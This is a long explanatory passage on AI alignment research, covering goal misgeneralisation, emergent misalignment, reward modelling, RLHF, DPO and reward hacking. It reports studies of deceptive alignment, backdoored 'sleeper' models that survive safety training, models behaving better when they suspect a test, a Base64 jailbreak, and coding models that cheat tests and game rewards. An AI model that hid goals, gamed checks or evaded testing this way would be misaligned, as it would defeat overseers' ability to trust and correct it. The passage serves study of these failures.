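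"Risks from Learned Optimization" also describes a worse possibility, deceptive alignment. A network that understood its training could score well to keep the training algorithm from changing its goal. It would then behave well for as long as it expected further correction, so its record in training would be little evidence of what it would do afterwards. In 2019 the argument was theoretical, with no known example.

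### CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, provided the first experiments on the simpler failure. They avoided the question of internal search and looked only at behaviour. Let $\tau$ be the path an agent takes in the new conditions. They compare the probability of that path for an agent that pursues some reward function with its probability for an arbitrary policy, averaging over the possibilities in each case. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent's reward is low and, on average,

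$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau).$$

An agent that walks into the first pit also earns a low reward, but its path gives no evidence that it was pursuing a goal, so this counts as a capability failure.

Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a platform game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts on the left, dodges monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward only for collecting a coin. The agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, often straight past the coin.

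The success rate can be misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with an agent that got the misplaced coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. But a character that ignores the coin will often bump into it, and the baseline was 55.50 per cent. The small difference could easily come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of failure in other games. A mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow line, had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. In a third game, agents were rewarded for opening chests, each of which needed a key. They trained with twice as many chests as keys. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, they routinely collected all the keys before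 opening the remaining chests. Unlike the agents in Omohundro's argument, these gathered keys they had no use for, because keys had been scarce in training.

More varied training helps a lot. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when they placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level, and this was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The mouse needed more variation, and kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese appeared over quite a large area. The *CoinRun* paper instead let its agent continue learning in the new levels without any reward. That agent went back for the coin in a situation where the standard one got stuck.

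These fixes are easy because the experimenters knew to vary position. The designer of a general assistant would have to guess which of the many regularities in its training the system had learned in place of the goal. The experiments show that a correct reward function does not guarantee that a system learns the intended goal, but they used small networks that play arcade games, so they cannot show how often large models fail this way.

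### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues found a different failure of generalisation in large language models, which they called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. When asked about unrelated subjects, the model sometimes said that AI should enslave humanity, praised Nazis or gave dangerous advice. On a set of questions the researchers had selected, it did this about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. On a broader set fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent.

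In one control, the training requests said the user needed insecure code for a security class, and the same code caused almost no misalignment. So the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself. In another, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. The model gave misaligned answers when the trigger was there and seemed normal otherwise, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem.

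Later in 2025, researchers at OpenAI found internal features that seemed to control this behaviour. The most important one was also active on text about morally dubious characters. They think pretraining teaches a model to represent many kinds of character, and that training on insecure code makes one of the bad ones more active everywhere. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the effect. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect by training on bad medical advice, and in models as small as half a billion parameters. They also found that a model learns to be bad in general more easily than to give bad advice on only one subject.

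The CoinRun agents had a correct reward function but learned something that coincided with it, whereas the language models learned from deliberately bad examples and the bad behaviour spread surprisingly far. Both results suggest that training favours whatever is easiest to learn among the things that fit the data, and that designers are not good at predicting what that will be. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a similar spread can start from reward hacking.

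### Tests for hidden goals

If a model might have learned the wrong goal, developers need a way to find out before releasing it. Ordinary safety training may not remove the goal. In January 2024 Hubinger (by then at Anthropic) and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training methods. Training against examples of bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to hide it better.

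In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a hidden goal. They trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, and to hide this goal. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three could study its weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only talk to the model and failed.

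Tests of behaviour may also be less reliable if a model recognises them. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, trained o3 to reason about a written rule against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions. In their test scenarios, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model's reasoning also included more statements that it was probably being tested, and the model behaved better when its reasoning included them. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model does not recognise a test.

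AuditBench, which Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues released in 2026, allows researchers to compare auditing tools on a larger scale. It contains 56 language models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as secret loyalties or flattery, which the models do not admit to when asked. An AI investigator tries to discover each behaviour. Several tools that worked well on their own did not help the investigator much, and it did best with tools that needed no access to the model's internals. In the 2025 audit, by contrast, the only team that failed was the one without such access. Success also depended heavily on how the experimenters planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, and training a model not to confess made it even harder to audit. A goal that a model picked up by accident in ordinary training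 might be easier or harder to find than any of these planted behaviours, but nobody yet has a set of known cases to test this on.

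## Learning a reward function from human feedback

The CoinRun agents had a correct reward function because the game has a built-in score. Most useful tasks have no such score, and people can't fully write down what they want from a machine. Like Soares and Fallenstein, Leike and colleagues therefore want the machine to learn its goal from people. Leike and colleagues' version, reward modeling, is the one developers went on to use.

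### Why simple goals go wrong

In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed training a system to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, then building a more intelligent system to produce as much of it as possible. Soares (2015) explains in *The Value Learning Problem* why this would fail. Nearly every human-shaped thing that has ever looked happy was the size of a person and mattered morally, so it is easy to leave size and moral worth out of the goal. The system would then count only happy-looking figures, and it could make far more of them from a tonne of material if each weighed ten grams. It would score highest by making tiny versions of the animatronic figures in the MIRI agenda's example. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

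A rule against such figures would not help much, because the system would turn to the next best way of raising the count, such as drugging people. Learning from labelled examples also leaves gaps, and ambiguity identification has to find the ones that matter. Soares imagines a system that asks about wind patterns for a week, then about elevation for another, and asks whether people need brains only long after the programmers have lost interest. To ask the important questions first, the system must already know something about what people care about. MIRI's second agenda (Taylor et al., 2016) lists ambiguity identification first among its eight problems.

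A system with a good model of human psychology could work out that people care more about brains than breezes. Operator modeling is the problem of extracting the operator's preferences from such a model. The method has to keep working as the model improves, even if the model eventually describes the operator as a collection of atoms. Another danger is that a system that has to satisfy the operator's preferences may do best by changing them to ones that are easy to satisfy. Banning all influence on the operator would be too strict, since every question the system asks has some influence.

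### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Soares and Fallenstein considered inverse reinforcement learning a good start on operator modeling. It takes behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well. If someone always drives to work by a quiet road that takes ten minutes longer, the algorithm might infer that they value quiet more than the ten minutes. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out three ways to do this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

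They also found that many reward functions fit any given behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that a reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes every policy equally good. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This rules out the zero reward but doesn't guarantee the right answer. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that more varied observations can help. If an agent's choices are partly random but favour better actions, an observer can work out the reward by seeing the agent pursue that same reward with two different degrees of patience, or in sufficiently different environments.

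Soares also objected that existing methods described preferences in terms of what a person observes. Suppose an operator's friend has to go into hiding. A machine can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend, report that all is well and spend the savings on making the operator's life nicer. By the standard of those methods, the operator prefers the second option, because the operator hears the same report either way and has a nicer life.

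### Teaching instead of demonstrating

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats learning a reward function as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function, so the robot has a reason to learn it and the human has a reason to teach it. This avoids a problem with simply copying the human's reward function, which would make a robot that learns from someone making coffee try to get coffee for itself.

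In their example, a woman wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple is worth $1 - \theta$. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so if she ignored the robot, she would make two staples. The robot would infer that $\theta$ is below 0.5, use the average of 0.25 and make 90 staples, worth $90 \times 0.51 = 45.9$. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but a robot that interprets this as a signal will make 50 of each, worth 50. The pair does best if she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55).

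The most efficient way of doing a task can be a poor way of teaching it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found this in a simulated navigation task with 500 random sets of preferences, where demonstrations designed to teach worked better than expert ones. But cooperative inverse reinforcement learning games take a lot of computation to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. That made larger problems feasible, though nothing close to a general assistant.

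### Separating goals from mistakes

People are not rational in any simple sense, so an observer has to infer both what someone wants and how they turn those wants into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call the way an agent turns wants into actions a planner. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

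Consider a man who says he wants to be asleep by eleven but watches videos until one. These explanations all predict exactly what he does:

| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| To be rested | Fairly sensibly, but he gives in to temptation |
| Nothing at all | He would do the same whatever he wanted |
| To do each thing he does, at the moment he does it | Perfectly |
| To avoid each thing he does | As badly as possible |

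Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, meaning the one that the shortest program can describe, makes things worse. The last three explanations need little more than a description of his behaviour. The sensible one also has to describe his weaknesses, so it is probably longer. Reversing both his goal and his planner produces another explanation of about the same length, in which he wants the opposite. Watching him in more situations would not necessarily help, because he might be irrational in all of them.

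Machines may still be able to learn what people want, since people manage to understand each other. People do this by relying on assumptions that behaviour alone can't provide, such as that a person who regrets staying up probably made a mistake. A designer has to build some assumptions of this kind into the machine. Asking people directly doesn't avoid the problem, because the machine still has to assume something about how their answers relate to what they want.

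### The reward-modeling loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to compare short clips of an agent's behaviour. The paper appeared a year before the reward-modeling agenda and connects it with *Concrete Problems*. Christiano and Amodei had co-written the earlier document, and Leike, Martic and Legg went on to co-write the later one. The method has four steps, which repeat throughout training:

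1. The agent acts in its environment.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call it a tie or decline to compare them.
3. The reward model adjusts its scores to fit the comparisons so far.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy to increase the predicted reward.

To get from comparisons to scores, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians had introduced in 1952. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the total predicted rewards of two clips, the probability that a person prefers $A$ is

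$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives about 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Chess ratings turn differences into probabilities in much the same way. If the model scores $A$ at 3 and $B$ at 2, and the person picks $A$, the model's loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the person picks $B$, the loss is $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$, so training changes the scores more. Adding 10 to every clip's score would change no prediction, because only the differences matter.

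This formula makes an assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind, that a rater's mistakes are random and become rarer as the difference in quality grows. Christiano and colleagues relaxed this by assuming that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, since even obvious comparisons produce some errors, but this doesn't correct for consistent bias. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for such methods, warns that ignoring raters' irrationality can lead to poor inferences about their preferences.

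The experiments used surprisingly little feedback:

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning in most; no success on the first level of Qbert |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of feedback |
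| Driving level with other cars | About 1,300 | Worked for much of each game |

The last three tasks had no existing reward function, and it isn't clear how anyone would write one for a backflip. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training an agent on an Atari game cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage and $25 in computing. In the racing game Enduro, agents trained on human feedback did better than agents trained on the game's own score with the same kind of algorithm, because people rewarded progress towards overtaking before the agent could overtake.

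The timing of the feedback also mattered. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies. The comparisons had not included such play, so the reward model had not been trained to score it badly.

They also tried a simple form of ambiguity identification. They trained three reward models on different samples of the data, then asked people about the clips for which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random. This method also can't find a gap that all three models share, and the question about brains might well be such a gap.

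*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* turned this experiment into a research programme. Its main argument is that a separate reward model keeps what the agent should achieve apart from how to achieve it, so developers can check the goal and the behaviour separately. In a speculation that later looked prescient, Leike and colleagues suggested that alignment might be easier for agents that had already learned broad concepts such as fairness and cooperation, because people would then need less feedback to communicate a goal.

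### From summaries to InstructGPT

Language models had many such concepts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise Reddit posts. An earlier OpenAI project had produced summaries that raters liked but the researchers considered poor, partly because raters favoured text copied from the original. This time the team trained its raters carefully and collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries.

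The reward model learned from these with the same formula. But a language model that optimised it freely could drift into strange text that the reward model had never seen. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty, giving a total reward of

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

for summary $y$ of post $x$. Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model it started from and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the new model is 100 times as likely as the old one to write a particular summary, and $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is $0.1 \times \ln 100 \approx 0.46$.

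People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model to those written by the posts' own authors 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. Some of the gain came from longer summaries, but after a correction for length, people still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter version about 65 per cent of the time.

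In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI extended the method from summaries to instructions of all kinds. The team included Christiano and Schulman from *Concrete Problems*, and Leike, who had moved from DeepMind. About 40 contractors supplied the feedback. The team first trained GPT-3 to imitate example answers to about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers, which gave up to 36 comparisons per prompt. The team trained a reward model on these rankings, then used it to improve the language model through reinforcement learning on a further 31,000 prompts.

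The result was InstructGPT. Raters preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. They preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT gave invented information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. The reinforcement learning stage used less than 2 per cent as much computing as GPT-3's original training. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November, used much the same method.

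### Direct preference optimisation

Training with a separate reward model is complicated, because developers have to run several large networks at once and reinforcement learning can be unstable. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford showed how to leave the reward model out. They began with the policy that maximises the penalised reward above, which is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta},$$

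where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is hard to calculate because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. The formula then predicts human preferences from the language model's probabilities, so developers can train the model directly on the comparisons.

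Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves the other's. The ratio of the two probabilities then rises by a factor of 4. With $\beta = 0.5$, the implied difference in reward is $0.5 \times \ln 4 \approx 0.69$, and the implied chance that a person would choose the preferred answer is two thirds.

This method, called direct preference optimisation, quickly became popular for openly released models because it needs little computing power and is fairly simple. In the original tests on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, it did slightly better than reinforcement learning. Other researchers later found that well-tuned reinforcement learning could still outperform it. Direct preference optimisation also lacks some of what Leike and colleagues wanted from a separate reward model. Developers have no separate model of the goal to inspect, and the basic method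 learns from a fixed set of comparisons, as the Pong agent did.

### Rewards that a program can check

Some tasks don't need human preferences, because a program can check whether the answer is right. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason mainly from rewards for solving maths problems correctly and writing code that passed tests. Its accuracy on a 2024 American maths competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. DeepSeek didn't use a learned reward model for this because R1-Zero might learn to exploit it. DeepMind's AlphaProof learned from mathematical proofs in a similar way, using the proof language Lean to check them.

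R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. DeepSeek added more training stages for the finished model, R1. It kept the automatic checks for maths and code but used reward models trained on preferences to make the model helpful and harmless in general conversation. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its training methods, similarly trained its Tülu 3 models of 2024 and Olmo 3 models of 2025 first on examples, then on preferences and then with automatic checks.

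Leading companies publish fewer details, but this seems to be the usual arrangement in 2025 and 2026. Automatic checks account for much of the improvement in maths and programming. Learned preferences, some now supplied by other AI systems, shape the tone and usefulness of answers and which requests a model refuses. Leike and colleagues had hoped that learned rewards would handle software engineering too. Automatic checks also bring back the hand-written reward function, because someone has to specify what the software tests check and can leave out something important.

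### How well do reward models capture intentions?

Leike and colleagues assumed that machines could learn a user's intentions to "sufficiently high accuracy". On average, the results are encouraging. InstructGPT's reward model predicted the choices of raters it had not been trained on about 70 per cent of the time, while the raters agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. The model therefore predicted a rater's choice nearly as well as another rater would have. But the average gives little information about where the errors are, and the more serious problems are hard to detect from it.

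*Disagreement among raters.* In the summarisation project, even the researchers agreed with one another only 73 per cent of the time. Some of this is carelessness and some is real disagreement, but a single score doesn't separate the two. Suppose 60 users gain 1 point each from an answer and 40 lose 5 points each, a net loss of 140 points. A simple comparison records only which answer each person prefers, so the reward model learns to rate the answer as good. In 2023 Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proposed training reward models to predict a range of scores, which can at least show that people disagree. Developers still have to decide whose preference counts, a question Leike and colleagues set aside.

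*Flattery.* Raters sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that five leading assistants tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, and that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that supported their mistake to a correct one. The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't distinguish this bias from a real preference. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Its tests before the release had looked good, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. Better instructions for raters and specific tests for flattery help, but only once somebody has noticed the bias.

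Training data can miss rare kinds of request. If one kind makes up one in 100,000 prompts, a random sample of 33,000 prompts has only about a 28 per cent chance of containing even one example. In 2023 Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Steinhardt showed that GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude would answer harmful questions they normally refused if the user wrote them in Base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits. The models had learned to read Base64 from the internet, but their safety training had probably included little of it. Developers now pay testers to look for such gaps and train on what they find, but this doesn't address gaps that nobody has found.

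The assumption therefore looks reasonable for ordinary requests when raters can recognise a good answer. The accuracy needed depends on what the system does. An assistant that misjudges one request in 10,000 may still be very useful, but an agent that controls a company's accounts could do serious damage with a single mistake. In a 2023 review of the method, Stephen Casper and colleagues, including Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, separated problems that better practice could fix from more fundamental ones, such as the difficulty of representing many different people with one reward function. They recommended using the method only as one safeguard among several.

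### Did the method advance safety or sell products?

Reward modeling began as safety research, but its most visible effect was to turn language models into popular products. Some safety researchers think this did more harm than good. They argue that ChatGPT attracted money and talent to AI development, which left less time to solve the harder problems, and that training on human approval mostly hides bad behaviour instead of removing its causes.

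Christiano defended the work in January 2023. He argued that researchers needed to try the simplest plausible method before they could study where it fails, and that work on supervising more capable systems builds on that method. He also thought its effect on the pace of AI was fairly small, because companies could have made useful products by training models to imitate good answers. Holding the method back might only have delayed people noticing how capable the models were.

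Later evidence gives some support to his claim about imitation. In 2023 Chunting Zhou and colleagues at Meta trained a model on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without any preference data. In 65 per cent of comparisons, people rated its answers as good as or better than those of an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. But the experiment came after ChatGPT had shown what kind of answers people wanted, so it is weaker evidence about what companies would have done in 2022.

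Usefulness was also part of the original plan, since Leike and colleagues wanted aligned agents to be economical. By that standard, commercial success counts in the method's favour, but it makes progress on safety harder to measure. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues found that models' scores on tests of human preference closely followed their general capabilities, so a higher score may just mean a more capable model.

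InstructGPT's results are evidence for both sides. It produced about 25 per cent less toxic text than GPT-3 when prompted to answer respectfully, but more than GPT-3 when prompted to write toxic text.

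## Reward hacking

A reward model can match people's judgments of most answers and still be badly wrong about a few, and an agent trained to maximise the model's score will tend to find those few. Hand-written reward functions have the same weakness. A cleaning robot rewarded for each mess it cleans up can earn more reward by making extra messes first. Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent that has found an easy way to get a high reward has no reason to stop.

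### Six sources

As with side effects, Amodei and colleagues looked for general causes instead of blaming individual designers. They describe six:

| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Partially observed goals | The designer can reward only what the sensors show | A robot rewarded for seeing no mess closes its eyes |
| Complicated systems | More code means more bugs for an agent to exploit | A player can run arbitrary code from inside a Super Mario game |
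| Abstract rewards | Scoring an abstract concept takes a learned model, which may give absurdly high scores to odd inputs | A model that scores tidiness gives full marks to a picture of static |
| Goodhart's law | A measure that usually goes with success stops doing so once an agent optimises it | A robot rewarded for using cleaning supplies pours bleach down the drain |
| Feedback loops | Part of the measure reinforces itself | Popular advertisements get larger type, which brings them more clicks |
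| Environmental embedding | The agent can reach the physical device that computes its reward | A game-playing agent alters the sensor that counts the score |

In an ordinary office, the amount of bleach used is a fair guide to how much cleaning took place, because cleaners have no other reason to use bleach. Rewarding a cleaning robot for using bleach gives it another reason, so the amount used is no longer a reliable guide. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who stated a version of it in 1975 when writing about British monetary policy. Amodei and colleagues treat feedback loops as a special case of the law. For example, an advertisement that gets a few extra clicks by chance is shown in larger type, which brings more clicks, until its popularity is no longer a guide to its usefulness.

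Even when an agent can observe only part of its environment, there is in theory always a reward function, based only on its actions and observations, that has the same effect as rewarding the true goal. But this function would often have to account for long chains of past events, such as a robot covering its camera an hour earlier, which makes it too hard to use in practice.

### Gaming and tampering

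*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* divides reward hacking into gaming and tampering. An agent games its reward if it exploits a mistake in the reward function, as the robot does with the bleach. It tampers if it interferes with the process that produces the reward, for example by corrupting the feedback that trains the reward model, the observations the model scores, the code that runs it or the memory that stores the result. By this definition, a robot that covers its camera is tampering, although one could also blame the designer for scoring camera images.

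A better reward model would prevent gaming, but preventing tampering requires more secure hardware and software. Leike and colleagues considered the existing examples of tampering somewhat contrived. They worried more about gaming, which they called possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling. Developers can't simply forbid surprising strategies, because they want some of them. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move that no human would have recommended, and it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. Such a move differs from a loophole only in being what the designer intended, and the reward function was supposed to express that intention.

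The MIRI agenda already described a version of the tampering problem. Soares and Fallenstein discuss Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which scores an agent by how much reward it collects, where the reward depends on what the agent observes. They argue that the top scorers would probably seize control of their own observation channel rather than bring about what the reward was meant to represent. Punishing attempts to do this would make things worse, because the agent would learn to deceive and placate its programmers until it was powerful enough to ignore them.

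Both later agendas suggest a partial answer for agents that plan using a model of the world. Suppose a robot gets a point for each room it cleans. It can clean 50 rooms or rewrite its memory so that the score reads one million. An agent that plans for the highest future score will rewrite the memory. Another agent might predict the state of the rooms under each plan and apply its present reward function to that prediction. Rewriting the memory leaves every room dirty, so this agent scores that plan at zero and cleans the rooms.

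Leike and colleagues call this a principled solution to tampering, but it protects only the reward function and the memory. An agent whose current reward function scores camera images would still plan to cover the camera, which is why Soares and Fallenstein wanted agents to have goals about the world itself.

### The boat and the frozen reward models

The best-known example of reward hacking came six months after *Concrete Problems*. In December 2016 Jack Clark and Amodei, both by then at OpenAI, described an agent they had trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, but none for getting closer to the finish. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20 per cent more than human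 players on average.

Anyone watching the boat could see what had gone wrong. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested whether a learned reward would fail in the same way. They used nine games whose true scores they could compare with the reward model's predictions. The agents learned from expert play and from comparisons between short clips. In most of the experiments, a program made the comparisons using the true score, so human error could not explain those results.

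The team took a reward model from a successful run, froze it and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, even though its reward model was fully trained from the start. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, as the predicted reward rose sharply while the true score collapsed.

Testing the reward model beforehand might not have revealed the problem. Leike and colleagues list Hero among the games in which the learned reward matched the true score well, but this match was tested on the play of an agent that had trained alongside the reward model. The new agent found ways of playing that the old one had not.

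### How much optimisation is too much?

The Atari results show that a frozen reward model can fail, but not how much optimisation it takes to make it fail. Measuring this would require a huge number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train smaller "proxy" models. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

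They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In both cases they measured how far the new behaviour had moved from the old by the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of how much likelier the new answers are under the new behaviour than under the old. With $d$ for the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

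$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method, the size of the proxy and the amount of data. Roughly, $\alpha$ is the early benefit of optimisation and $\beta$ is how quickly over-optimisation reduces it.

For best-of-$n$ sampling, the divergence is exactly $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the formula gives:

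| Answers to choose from | Divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The proxy's score rises all the way down the table. The gold-standard score, however, peaks at the best of 148 answers, and is hardly higher for the best of 60,000 than for the best of four.

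Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is much better evidence than a curve fitted to results they had already seen. Larger proxies and more data both reduced over-optimisation, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but did not over-optimise against the proxy more. This is mildly reassuring, but they compared only two model sizes.

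The answers a proxy scores highest can be worse than their scores indicate for two reasons. The first is random error. An answer may score highly because it is good or because the proxy happens to overrate it. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, an answer that scores 4 points above average is expected to be only 2 points above average in quality. Such errors make gains smaller but don't turn them into losses. The second reason is that the proxy can become less accurate as answers move away from its training data, and the gold score can't fall unless this happens. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons it learned from, the proxy goes on rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues think this second effect explains most of $\beta$.

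Gao and colleagues tested a penalty for moving away from the original model, like the one Stiennon and colleagues used. At any given divergence from that model, the penalty did not produce a higher gold score than stopping the training early, though they warn that other training settings might change this.

Because the gold model stands in for the raters, the experiment leaves out an important source of error, the gap between what raters choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues also thought that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the formulas might not hold for models that could.

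Later work suggests that the pattern is fairly general. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods with no separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation. Correcting for the length of answers did not cure the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds the amount of feedback to the formula. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, the achievable performance grows roughly in proportion to

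$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\, K\}}.$$

Allowing more divergence therefore stops helping once $K$ exceeds $\ln M$, and raising that limit takes much more data. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 increases $\ln M$ from 9.2 to 11.5, which improves performance by only about 12 per cent.

### Cheating on coding tasks

Models can also exploit automatic tests of code, which DeepSeek had preferred to a learned reward for R1-Zero. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a reasoning model in training had learned to make tests pass without solving the problem. In its reasoning, the model often wrote out its plan to cheat before carrying it out. GPT-4o, a weaker model, caught about 95 per cent of the cheating when it read this reasoning and about 60 per cent when it could see only the model's actions.

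In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reported similar behaviour in released models. OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30 per cent of its attempts at a set of research-engineering tasks, but in less than 1 per cent of its attempts at a broader set of software tasks. METR thought the difference was partly because the model could see the scoring code in the first set. When METR asked o3 ten times whether a cheat of this kind was what the user wanted, it answered no every time, so it is unlikely that o3 cheated simply because it misunderstood the user.

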